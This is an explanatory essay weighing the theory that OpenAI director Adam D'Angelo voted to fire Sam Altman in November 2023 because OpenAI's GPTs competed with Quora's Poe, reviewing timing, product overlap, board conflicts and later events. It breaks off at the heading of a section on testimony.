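# Did Adam D'Angelo back Sam Altman's firing because OpenAI's GPTs competed with Poe?

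## The firing, the two products and how the theory arose

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. The directors gave a reason in general terms and no examples. Five days later Altman had the job back. Adam D'Angelo, a director who had voted for the dismissal, was also the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site that runs a chatbot platform named Poe. Eleven days before the firing, Altman had presented a competing product, customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. While Altman was out, many people tried to guess what had happened, and one explanation that caught on, referred to here as the Poe theory, was that D'Angelo backed the firing because GPTs threatened Poe.

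### The board and the vote

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that OpenAI set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit because it needed money from private investors to keep building its systems. The nonprofit's board kept control of both and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board.

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors. They were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of the firing, which Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from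 OpenAI* reproduces. This was meant as a safeguard, but it left D'Angelo with a stake in Quora and none in OpenAI, which his accusers would use against him.

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman. The board had six members, so a majority required all four votes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account, dates the vote to 16 November. Altman learned of it at noon the next day, on a video call with everyone on the board except Brockman, who lost his seat minutes later.

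The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him. Brockman resigned that evening. On 19 November the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who fired Altman to keep his seat, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* recorded.

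### Poe, GPTs and conflicts of interest

Quora opened Poe to the public in early 2023. Poe's users can talk to chatbots from many companies in one place and build their own. In April 2023, Semafor reported that D'Angelo expected Poe to become a kind of web browser for AI, with services from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic side by side. Quora added a storefront for custom bots that October.

OpenAI announced GPTs on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its developer conference. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular job by writing instructions and adding files or tools, without coding. At the same event OpenAI announced the GPT Store, a marketplace where people could offer the GPTs they had made. The store had not opened when the board fired Altman, and OpenAI postponed it after the upheaval. TechRadar's *OpenAI's GPT App store won't arrive this year* quotes a memo in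 which OpenAI told developers that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy". The store opened in January 2024.

A director has a conflict of interest when their other interests could affect their judgement. Siegler, in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, borrows a definition in which "serving one interest could involve working against another". Even a serious conflict may not change how someone votes. The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal, which means not taking part in the decision that the conflict concerns.

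Resigning is a drastic way to resolve a conflict of interest, but OpenAI directors had done it before. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that use OpenAI's technology (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk left in 2018, which OpenAI attributed to a possible future conflict with Tesla's work on self-driving cars, according to *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). D'Angelo stayed on the board, but his two roles were never a secret. Semafor's April article about Poe described him as a member of OpenAI's board. The people who later accused him were therefore reinterpreting an interest that was already public.

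### How the theory arose

People blamed the GPT Store for the firing before anyone blamed Poe. Within hours of the announcement, an anonymous Reddit user, Anxious_Bandicoot126, claimed to be close to the situation and wrote that Altman's plans for the store and for revenue sharing had "crossed a line" and that the board had to act to protect OpenAI's principles. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had sources in the dispute, also singled out DevDay and the introduction of the store as the moment when Altman pushed "too far, too fast". Both posts soon appeared in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a discussion that Larks (2023) had opened on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there doubted the Reddit user, whose other comments did not sound like an insider's. Neither post mentioned Poe. The complaint in both posts was that OpenAI was becoming too commercial, which is close to the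 opposite of a complaint that it was hurting somebody's business.

Poe entered the discussion on OpenAI's own developer forum, where someone started a thread about a day after the firing, *Future of the GPT store in limbo?*, asking whether developers would still get to earn money from their GPTs. A participant passed on the rumour that the store had been the last straw for the board ("emphasis on speculation") and called this "rather ironic", since the chief executive of Quora had a similar platform called Poe. The remark probably dates from 18 or 19 November, because a later reply, which links to a news story of the 20th, describes the conversation as having happened "the other day". The participant connected the firing, the GPT store and Poe, but did not accuse D'Angelo of backing the firing because the products competed.

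Over the weekend, Sutskever had been the obvious suspect for leading the firing. He had broken the news to Altman himself, and Swisher's sources put him at the centre of events. But at a quarter past eight on Monday morning, 20 November, he posted that he deeply regretted his participation. His change of mind within three days suggested that somebody else might have led the firing, which would explain why the accusation against D'Angelo spread that day.

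Scott Stevenson, a user of X, reasoned this way that afternoon. He asked who was "the driving force at the board table", given how loosely Sutskever had held his opinion. He thought it increasingly likely to be D'Angelo, "who was likely upset that his product launch got destroyed by Custom GPTs". He suggested that by "not consistently candid", the board's official reason, D'Angelo meant that Altman had not warned him that OpenAI was about to "humiliate me by competing with my product launch", and that the complaint had then grown into a general one about trust. Stevenson inferred this from the timing of events and hedged it ("if this is what happened"). He linked to a post of D'Angelo's but cited nobody with knowledge of the vote. Stevenson's post had 531,100 views when Know Your Meme captured it, within two days.

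On the same day, a Reddit user named Bakagami- made the case at greater length and more angrily on r/singularity, a forum for enthusiasts of advanced AI. Bakagami- asked how the head of Quora could be on OpenAI's board at all, since Poe let people create bots and had just introduced revenue sharing for their creators, which was "EXACTLY" what GPTs were going to do. D'Angelo, the user wrote, had "absolutely nothing to gain from a successful OpenAI but everything to lose". Bakagami- supposed that the independent directors needed only to win over Sutskever to have a majority. The user also reported seeing the phrase "Dev Day was a mistake" several times over the previous day, and said the cryptic message now seemed to make sense. The post drew 142 comments.

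No one can be identified as the theory's originator. The developer forum remark probably came before both of Monday's posts, but it contained no accusation, and there is no sign that Stevenson or Bakagami- had read it. Anyone who knew both products could have thought of the theory, and several people probably did so independently.

Gary Marcus, a former academic and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the idea that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had caused the drama "wildly popular" on X. He also noted that Altman later rejected it. The view counts suggest that the theory was popular, but that many other posts were too. Sutskever's expression of regret had 24.8 million views. A post blaming Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, went up six minutes before Stevenson's and reached 336,100 views. It also mentioned D'Angelo, as a friend of both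 Moskovitz and Altman and a director of Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz denied any involvement.

During the negotiations, The Information described D'Angelo as one of the central figures in the power struggle. It reported that former Quora employees remembered him as stubborn, and one said that no employee had ever talked him out of a position. This was about his temperament and unrelated to Poe, but it suited readers who were looking for a ringleader. By 22 November the theory had reached consumer technology news. BGR's *Every ChatGPT user needs to know what happened at OpenAI this week* (2023) compared Poe's October storefront with the GPTs announced a month later and found "clear competition" between them. The writer, Chris Smith, also joked that Altman might have eaten someone's yogurt, and he did not commit himself to anything beyond the existence of that competition.

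### The board's silence

The theory was a guess based on timing, and it could spread this far because the directors gave people so little to check it against. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) called the announcement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards and noted that many people therefore expected a scandal. No scandal emerged. OpenAI declined to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candour was about. According to Hacking But Legal's *Speculation*, the New York Times could not reach any of the four directors on the Saturday. In a memo to staff on Sunday night, the four directors repeated the charge in slightly different words, "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", again without giving an example. *Speculation*, published the same night, considers three possible causes of the firing without mentioning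 Poe, so not every commentator felt obliged to address the theory yet.

OpenAI's managers mostly disclosed what had not caused the firing. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. When Shear took over, he wrote that he had checked and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Once scandal, safety and Sutskever's leadership of the firing are set aside, a private grudge begins to look like the remaining explanation. This reasoning is weak because the board's stated reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid", also remained. But without an example, that phrase fits almost any story, including Stevenson's, and the employees complained in their letter that they had asked for specifics many times and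 had never received written evidence. A week after Altman's return, a columnist was still arguing in *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023) that the board's silence was increasingly conspicuous.

People also offered other explanations for the firing: a dispute between safety and commercial speed, a boardroom coup over a mere difference of opinion, and a rumour that a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning called Q* had alarmed people inside the company. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published reporting that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought strongly supported the safety explanation. Another theory held that Altman himself had conflicts of interest. Every's *The Case Against Sam Altman* (2023) pointed out that he had been trying to raise billions for a chip company that could sell to OpenAI, and separately for a device that would run its models.

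### What the theory claims

Posts on X and Reddit do not come with numbered premises, but the argument in them can take that form without much violence:

1. D'Angelo ran Quora and stood to gain from Poe's success.
2. GPTs and the planned GPT Store competed with Poe and threatened it.
3. The threat, or the lack of any warning about it, gave D'Angelo a motive to want Altman gone.
4. He voted to fire Altman because of that motive.
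5. Without D'Angelo's motive the board would not have fired Altman.

If D'Angelo ran Poe and GPTs competed with it, he had a conflict of interest. Much of what circulated on 20 November went little further than that and treated the rest of the theory as obvious. But the rest requires separate claims about D'Angelo's motives and about what the three other directors would have done without him.

The strong version of the theory is that Poe was the reason for D'Angelo's vote or, more ambitiously, for the firing itself. Stevenson suggested the more ambitious form when he looked for a driving force. D'Angelo's vote was necessary to the majority, but so were the votes of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, none of whom ran Quora, which owns Poe. Anyone who thinks Poe explains the whole firing has to explain how D'Angelo got the other three to vote with him.

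The weak version of the theory is that D'Angelo's stake in Poe influenced his judgement. He may have sincerely believed that Altman was not candid, but been a little quicker to reach that belief, or less willing to give Altman another chance, because OpenAI had just started competing with Poe. This is consistent with everything the board announced, and it is very hard to refute because D'Angelo himself might not know whether his stake influenced him.

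## The circumstantial case: timing, competition and the vote

The people who accused D'Angelo on 20 November 2023 argued from public facts about the similarity of the two products, the timing of events and who sat on OpenAI's board. Those facts establish that GPTs competed with Poe, but they are much weaker evidence of why D'Angelo voted as he did.

### Poe and GPTs compared

Quora began letting any Poe user make a custom bot from a short written prompt in April 2023, seven months before ChatGPT had custom bots. VentureBeat's *Poe introduces chatbot creation feature with simple text prompts* named Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, as the direct competitor. By the autumn Poe ran on models from four large companies, and VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI* described D'Angelo's plan to let anyone connect other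 models.

Quora announced payments for bot creators on 25 October, a date that PYMNTS took from D'Angelo's blog post. D'Angelo called the programme the first of its kind, according to TRPlane. Twelve days later OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) promised a store that month and earnings for builders "in the coming months". People needed a paid ChatGPT plan to use GPTs at first, and the cheapest, ChatGPT Plus, cost $20 a month, the price that *OpenAI launches GPT Store* gives. In mid-November the two services compared as follows:

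| | Poe | GPTs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the bots | Any user, by writing a prompt and choosing a model; developers can also connect bots from their own servers | Subscribers, by describing the bot in a chat and adding files, tools or outside services | VentureBeat; OpenAI |
| Whose models run them | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's, plus any that outside developers connect | OpenAI's | VentureBeat; OpenAI |
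| How users find them | A web address for each bot and a curated selection | A shared link; search and leaderboards once the store opens | VentureBeat; OpenAI |
| What subscribers pay | $20 a month | $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus | VentureBeat; *OpenAI launches GPT Store* |
| How creators earn | A share of the revenue from each new subscriber their bot brings in; a fee per message to follow; US residents only | Nothing yet; later, money according to how many people use the GPT | PYMNTS; OpenAI |

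Suppose an American wants to make a bot that explains the rules of board games. On Poe, she writes a few sentences of instructions, picks ChatGPT or Claude Instant as the model, and gets a link to send to her friends. Quora pays to run the model. If three people subscribe to Poe because of her bot, she earns at most $60, since TRPlane put the payment at up to $20 per subscriber. She cannot yet charge per message, because Poe added that option only in April 2024 (*Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization*, 2024).

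To make the same bot as a GPT, she pays $20 for ChatGPT Plus. She describes what she wants in a conversation, uploads the rulebooks for the bot to use, and switches on web search. She can share the link immediately, but only with people who also pay for ChatGPT, and she earns nothing until OpenAI starts its own payments.

The board-game bot's creator could easily publish it on both services in an afternoon, so they had to compete for her friends rather than for her. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT and finds the bot there has one less reason to spend another $20 on Poe, although Poe still offered a choice of models.

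Later figures suggest that Quora had reason to worry. When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* reported more than 3 million GPTs after two months. *Investing in Quora and Poe*, by a16z, a Quora investor, reported over a million bots on Poe. Neither figure measures how many people used them, but the claim that GPTs threatened Poe looks sound.

### What the eleven days can show

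The order of events fits the theory. Quora introduced creator payments, then OpenAI held DevDay, and then the board voted. OpenAI had promised to open the GPT Store before the end of the month, so anyone who wanted to stop it had only a few weeks to act.

But the sequence only makes it possible that GPTs were a cause. Other quarrels came before the vote too. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, drew from the New York Times's reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should fill the empty seats. The columnist who complained about the board's silence in *OpenAI’s board needs to say something* had also heard that Altman was quietly trying to get other directors to vote Toner off the board. She had recently co-written a paper that praised the safety efforts of Anthropic. A firing in mid-November follows those disputes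 just as neatly as it follows DevDay. (When the directors first discussed removing Altman became known only later.)

The argument from timing also depends on when D'Angelo learned about GPTs, which remains unknown. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the board. Stevenson supposed that Altman had given D'Angelo no warning but offered no evidence.

If D'Angelo had known for months, the eleven days lose most of their significance, because he would have had the same motive all summer, when Altman was not fired. A defender of the theory could answer that knowing about a plan is different from watching Altman present it on stage less than two weeks after D'Angelo's own launch. That is psychologically plausible, but it changes the proposed motive from money to wounded pride, which is harder to check.

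If D'Angelo learned of GPTs at DevDay or just before, Stevenson's version becomes more plausible. But a director with no chatbot business might also object to hearing about a major product so late, so even if D'Angelo did resent the lack of warning, that would not show that he resented it because of Poe. Altman would also have had a legitimate reason to keep the plans from D'Angelo in particular, since D'Angelo ran a competitor.

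D'Angelo was unlikely to have been surprised that OpenAI was moving in this direction. In April he told Semafor that many AI laboratories lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product, but that OpenAI would eventually acquire it. In July OpenAI let users give ChatGPT standing instructions, and it had also tested plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services. GPTs combined and extended these features.

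### Quora as customer and competitor

D'Angelo stood to gain from a successful OpenAI, because a better or cheaper OpenAI model made Poe a better or cheaper product. He told Semafor that Quora had been an OpenAI customer "for a while" and described the business this way: "Customers pay us and then we pay the AI labs." Bakagami-, the Reddit user who made the case at length, was wrong to write that D'Angelo had nothing to gain from OpenAI's success.

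Poe was in an uncomfortable position, though, because it depended on a supplier that sold the same thing to the same people. Poe had to pay OpenAI's price whenever a subscriber used one of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI had to cover only its own costs, which were presumably lower. Both companies charged $20 a month, so OpenAI could afford to give its subscribers more for the money, and it could now offer them custom bots as well. This cost disadvantage would be a better basis for alleging an economic motive than the resemblance between the two companies' storefronts.

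Firing Altman would not have ended the competitive pressure on Poe. Any chief executive of OpenAI would have had the same cost advantage and much the same reason to use it. Paying customers already had GPTs by 17 November. The board's announcement did not mention them, and the directors' first choice as interim chief executive was Murati, the chief technology officer, who was unlikely to scrap the company's newest product. To get rid of GPTs, D'Angelo would have needed a second decision after the firing, and he would have had to justify it to colleagues with no stake in Poe.

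Perhaps D'Angelo needed only to delay the GPT store. It did slip from November to January, and a more cautious chief executive might have held it back for longer. The early rumours that DevDay had gone "too far, too fast" would fit a board that wanted to slow the company down, and D'Angelo could then have got his delay by agreeing with the other directors. Toner (2023) denied this motive when she resigned at the end of November, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She was defending her own decision, so her denial does not settle the matter. Still, delaying one feature of a competitor's product by a couple of months is a weak reason to dismiss the best-known chief executive in the industry.

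It is also unclear whether a damaged OpenAI would have been good for Poe. If the 700 employees had carried out their threat to go to Microsoft, Quora would have faced trouble at the supplier of some of its most popular models, and the people who built GPTs would have worked for a much richer company. But Poe was unusually well placed to survive a collapse. It already offered Claude, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, so a customer who gave up on ChatGPT could find all of them in one app. D'Angelo had said in April that he did not expect a single AI lab to win.

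D'Angelo may not have foreseen the turmoil. The columnist thought the board had hoped for more time to explain itself before the threat of mass resignations forced a compromise. If D'Angelo expected a fairly orderly change of chief executive, he cannot have been counting on chaos to help Poe. He would have needed the new chief executive to treat Poe more favourably than Altman had, and it is hard to see why he would have expected that.

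### One vote out of four

The theory's strongest argument is that the firing needed all four votes. If D'Angelo voted for it because of Poe, and would otherwise have voted against it, then without Poe, Altman would not have been fired, even though Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had reasons of their own.

But their reasons were just as necessary as his. Even if the theory's assumptions are correct, Poe would be one of at least two necessary causes, and the vote count gives no reason to single it out as the explanation.

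The argument also assumes that D'Angelo would have voted to keep Altman if Quora had never built Poe. But the three other directors who voted to remove Altman did not run a chatbot company. Toner said in a 2024 interview that "all four of us who fired him" had stopped believing what Altman told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If that complaint was enough for three directors, it could have been enough for D'Angelo. The comparison is imperfect because Toner had reason to think that Altman wanted her off the board, but that does not show that D'Angelo also needed a personal reason to vote against him.

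A defender of the theory could still argue that D'Angelo wanted Altman gone because of Poe and talked the other directors into it. This has some support in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, in which Sutskever later testified that either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together had asked him to collect screenshots supporting his concerns about Altman. A director looking for a pretext might ask for that, but so might a conscientious one who did not want to fire a chief executive on hearsay. D'Angelo also could not have won over Toner and McCauley by telling them that GPTs were bad for Quora, so he would have needed a case that they found convincing on other grounds. Those grounds would then explain their votes, even if he had been insincere in presenting them.

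### Hoffman, Zilis and the director who stayed

The departures of two other directors in 2023 support the theory more than the vote count does, because they suggest that OpenAI treated smaller conflicts of interest than D'Angelo's as serious.

Reid Hoffman gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in March to invest in the company's customers, some of which his venture capital firm, Greylock, was already funding. He said he wanted to "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" (Malay Mail, 2023) and that the board had been "very careful to monitor and avoid any conflicts to date" (NECN). But two days after Altman's firing, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Altman had asked him to leave and had been adamant about it. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called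 Pi, and had been telling people that his role there was small.

Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board on 23 March, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, and the public heard no reason at the time. She was an executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and the mother of several of his children. Evidence about her position came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that she had often acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's founders until Musk began building a competitor, xAI, in 2023. At one point she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI or distance herself. A conflict of interest is therefore a likely reason for her departure, though the timing alone does not prove it. She had still taken part in important decisions before then, and Local News Matters (2026) reported that she voted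 to approve the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion.

D'Angelo kept his seat, although Poe had opened to the public the month before Hoffman left. The reason for the different outcomes is not known. One possible justification is that Inflection developed models that competed with OpenAI's, whereas Poe bought access to OpenAI's models. But that distinction does not fit Hoffman's public explanation, which was about investing in OpenAI's customers. D'Angelo ran Quora, which was an OpenAI customer.

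Recusal might not have solved the problem either, because nearly all of OpenAI's business involved AI. Speaking to Fortune in December 2023 about technology directors with outside interests in AI, the corporate governance expert Nell Minow doubted that missing particular briefings or votes would be enough, because AI "issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy".

The board may have tolerated a conflict of interest and kept D'Angelo because it wanted to avoid another vacancy. It had shrunk from nine members to six after Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. D'Angelo's staying on the board is therefore weaker evidence that Altman and the other directors had looked at Poe and thought it harmless. The departures also lowered the majority needed to fire Altman from five votes to four, the number of directors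 who voted to remove him.

Reporting from that November points to Toner, rather than D'Angelo, as the director at risk of removal. Altman was reportedly trying to remove her and needed the support of her colleagues, including D'Angelo. Hoffman's earlier removal nevertheless suggests a possible motive absent from the posts of 20 November, that D'Angelo acted to protect his own seat. Altman had already pushed Hoffman out over a competing chatbot, and D'Angelo might have expected to be next once OpenAI launched its own version of Poe's main feature.

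## What Altman and D'Angelo said and did afterwards

In a thread on X on 30 November 2023 (UTC) announcing his return as chief executive, Altman (2023) disclosed that D'Angelo had offered to give up his board seat. That offer is odd if D'Angelo was afraid of losing the seat as Hoffman had lost his. Altman had more reason than almost anyone to accuse D'Angelo of acting for Poe, but he defended him.

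### Altman's defence of D'Angelo

Altman acknowledged that people had asked about D'Angelo's "potential conflict of interest running Quora and Poe". He wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about this with him and the board and had done whatever the situation required, "recusing himself when appropriate and even offering to leave the Board" if the others ever thought it necessary. He added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that having a customer on the board had been helpful.

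Marcus took this as a rejection of the Poe theory, but Altman only defended the way D'Angelo had handled the conflict. He did not discuss why D'Angelo had voted to fire him, and he gave no examples of recusal. If D'Angelo had stepped out of discussions about GPTs, he could hardly have complained that nobody warned him about them, as Stevenson's version of the theory holds. But "when appropriate" might refer only to contracts between OpenAI and Quora. D'Angelo did not recuse himself from the vote on Altman, and Altman did not suggest that he should have.

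How far to trust the post depends on what Altman stood to gain from it. He had good reason to resent D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him two weeks earlier. But D'Angelo was now one of only three directors, who would choose the rest of the board, and Altman had no seat, so it would have been foolish to pick a fight with him.

Still, Altman could have been polite without being specific. He simply thanked Toner and McCauley for their contributions, but he made factual claims about D'Angelo that any of the former directors could have contradicted. That makes the recusals and the offer to leave fairly credible. They are evidence that D'Angelo managed his conflict of interest, though a director can disclose a conflict and still be swayed by it. The offer to resign is also weaker evidence if he expected his colleagues to decline it.

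Altman had another reason to be generous, because it would have been awkward for him to argue that an outside business should disqualify a director. His own chip and device projects had drawn criticism that month, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) later described his fortune as spread over some 400 other companies. He wrote that a successful OpenAI would have complicated relationships with many other organisations, and that it planned to handle the resulting conflicts by disclosing them fully and letting the board decide what to do, a rule that also suited him.

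The remark about customers also seems at odds with Hoffman's stated reason for leaving, which was that he wanted to invest in OpenAI's customers. By November, Altman was presenting it as an advantage that D'Angelo ran a company that was an OpenAI customer.

### How D'Angelo kept his seat

Altman and others initially pressed the existing directors, including D'Angelo, to resign, and the talks stalled partly for that reason, according to InvestmentNews' *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI*. On Sunday 19 November, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that the executives and investors trying to bring Altman back had reached an impasse over the make-up and role of the board. The board appointed Shear instead of bringing Altman back. D'Angelo became crucial to the negotiations after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI Director Who Helped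 Oust Altman Now Key Player in Startup's Future* (2023), a summary of a Bloomberg profile.

Under the compromise between the two sides, Altman got his job back but not his board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, reportedly to represent the old board on the new one. He may also have been easier for Altman to accept than Toner, whom Altman had been trying to remove. Sutskever had publicly regretted the firing, so he would have been a poor representative for the directors who still defended it.

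D'Angelo's part in the talks fits badly with a plan to protect Poe, because he helped to reinstate Altman, who had just launched GPTs. By then, however, OpenAI's staff would probably have moved to Microsoft if Altman had not returned, and that could have been worse for Quora. A director would have wanted to limit the damage whether he had voted for selfish or honest reasons.

Altman and D'Angelo spent time together on Thanksgiving, the day after OpenAI announced the deal. VentureBeat saw the meeting as a public attempt to move past the dispute. It also said their relationship had reportedly soured in recent years as they clashed over OpenAI's direction and governance. If so, D'Angelo had a quarrel with Altman that did not depend on Poe.

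One could argue that Altman's allies would not have kept D'Angelo on the board if they believed he had fired Altman to help Poe. He should then have been the easiest of the four directors to force out, since they could have accused him of betraying his duty to OpenAI. Instead he stayed, and Toner and McCauley, who had no chatbot business, left.

But Altman could not choose the board freely, because the old directors had to agree to a new one, and he may have had to accept D'Angelo to get their agreement. The concession may also have looked temporary. A source told The Verge that the initial board's only purpose was to vet and appoint a larger one of up to nine people, according to SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023). When Altman formally returned a week later, the new chairman, Taylor, said that the directors would focus on building a "qualified, diverse board" (Fortune, 2023).

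D'Angelo's long stay on the board afterwards is harder to explain as a concession. In March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed the firing, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors, and D'Angelo kept his seat, as NTD reported. In May, Altman and D'Angelo began leading a new safety and security committee with Taylor and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). In September, OpenAI reorganised the committee, keeping D'Angelo but not Altman, and gave it the power to delay a model's launch until safety concerns were resolved (Fortune, 2024).

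This would have been a strange job to give someone whom the other directors suspected of sabotaging OpenAI for Poe's benefit. Their trust is not entirely independent evidence, because D'Angelo belonged to the small board responsible for choosing new directors, but that trust lasted. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the company after its reorganisation in October 2025, lists him as an independent director of the nonprofit that controls it. By June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, he was the only director from the group that ousted Altman who still had a seat. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, updated on 16 July 2026, also includes him, and he appears to have remained on the board since.

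This shows what other people were willing to accept, which is only indirect evidence of D'Angelo's motives. Altman may have misread him, or may have suspected that Poe had some influence on the vote and decided D'Angelo was worth keeping anyway. But Altman had served with D'Angelo for years and knew far more about him than the people speculating on X and Reddit. His willingness to keep working with D'Angelo counts against the strong version of the theory, and much less against the weak one.

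### D'Angelo on OpenAI as a competitor

Mehta asked D'Angelo about Quora's relationship with OpenAI in a 2024 TechCrunch article, *An interview with Quora CEO Adam D'Angelo*. According to a summary by Best of AI, D'Angelo did not see OpenAI as a competitor and expected the companies to collaborate more. He called Quora a "big customer" of OpenAI, which was the largest source of models for Poe.

D'Angelo had already treated the AI companies as suppliers seven months before the firing, when he compared Poe to a web browser in his interview with Semafor. So he had not invented this view to defend himself, and he could have sincerely thought of OpenAI as a supplier in November 2023.

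The comparison became less convincing once OpenAI had its own marketplace for custom bots. The Best of AI summary notes that Poe and the GPT Store shared problems such as spam, bots with nearly identical names, and developers who struggled to get noticed. Quora also planned to fund Poe through subscriptions instead of advertising, which put it in direct competition with ChatGPT Plus. Quora's investor a16z was open about the rivalry with single-model platforms, of which ChatGPT was the best known, and asked "Why use one platform with one model" when a Poe subscription would buy access to all of them.

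D'Angelo also had obvious reasons to play down the competition. He depended on OpenAI for models, and calling it a competitor while he sat on its board would have drawn attention to his conflict of interest. So his answer is not a good reason to doubt that GPTs threatened Poe. It is also weak evidence about why he voted to fire Altman, because he might have said the same thing whatever his reasons were.

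### The GPT Store and Quora's funding

OpenAI opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024, while D'Angelo was one of its three directors. If he had supported the firing to stop the store, he gained a two-month delay at most, despite now having a third of the board's votes instead of a sixth.

That does not prove that he had never wanted to stop the store. To block it, he would have needed the support of Taylor or Summers, and any objection from him would have looked terrible after the accusations of November. He may have recused himself, or the board may never have voted on the launch. His apparent acceptance of the store in January would be expected if the Poe theory were false, but a chastened director might have behaved the same way if it were true.

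The day before the store opened, a16z announced that it had led a new investment in Quora to support Poe. The round was $75 million, much of it to pay people who made bots, according to Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams*. David George, the a16z partner who wrote the announcement, joined Quora's board and ranked Poe among the five largest generative AI services. D'Angelo still had a conflict of interest after the crisis, and it had, if anything, grown, because he was helping to govern OpenAI, which had promised to pay the makers of GPTs, while raising money to pay the makers of bots on Poe.

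The investment makes Stevenson's claim that GPTs had "destroyed" D'Angelo's product launch look exaggerated. Professional investors knew about GPTs and still put a large sum into Poe two months later. They presumably thought a service offering models from many companies could survive alongside ChatGPT.

But the same investment suggests a motive that the theory's early supporters did not mention. Funding rounds often take weeks or months to arrange, so D'Angelo may have been talking to investors when Altman presented GPTs at DevDay. A new competitor from a company as well known as OpenAI would have been especially unwelcome during those talks, even if Poe could survive it in the long run. This is speculation, because it is not public when the talks began. If they began only after Altman's return, they could not have given D'Angelo a motive to fire him.

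### Poe and D'Angelo in 2026

In 2026 D'Angelo announced layoffs at Quora and said that its question-and-answer site was profitable but had been subsidising Poe. He had decided that "it was time for Poe to stand on its own financially", as Laffaz quotes him. Quora cut the team working on Poe and some of the administrative staff who supported both products, but did not say how many people lost their jobs. Laffaz mentioned growing competition from ChatGPT, the AI search company Perplexity and the AI laboratories' own apps.

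D'Angelo's vote could depend only on what he believed in November 2023, when he did not know how Poe would fare over the next three years. Two months after the vote, investors were still optimistic enough to pay for Poe's expansion. Someone who believes the Poe theory might still see how Poe fared as proof that he had been right to fear OpenAI.

It is also unclear how much GPTs contributed to Poe's difficulties. Competition from ChatGPT includes everything that OpenAI added to it after 2023, and Perplexity and the other laboratories would have competed with Poe even if OpenAI had never built GPTs. The business D'Angelo described in his announcement had grown on another product's profits, and such a business can get into trouble for many reasons. Poe's success or failure doesn't show whether D'Angelo voted honestly. Even if GPTs had caused all of Poe's losses, that would confirm only that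 he had a motive, not that he acted on it.

D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive in November 2026, when John Peacock took over, and became its executive chair. He may now be less involved in running Poe day to day, but he still has a leading role at the company that owns it, so the change has reduced his conflict of interest without removing it.

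## Testimony, investigation and reporting on the reasons for the firing

OpenAI's leaders were arguing about D'Angelo's conflict of interest seven months before GPTs existed. The public learned this in early 2026, when a court unsealed evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The evidence included parts of depositions (sworn pretrial interviews), and Toner discussed Poe at some length in hers.

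### The attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023

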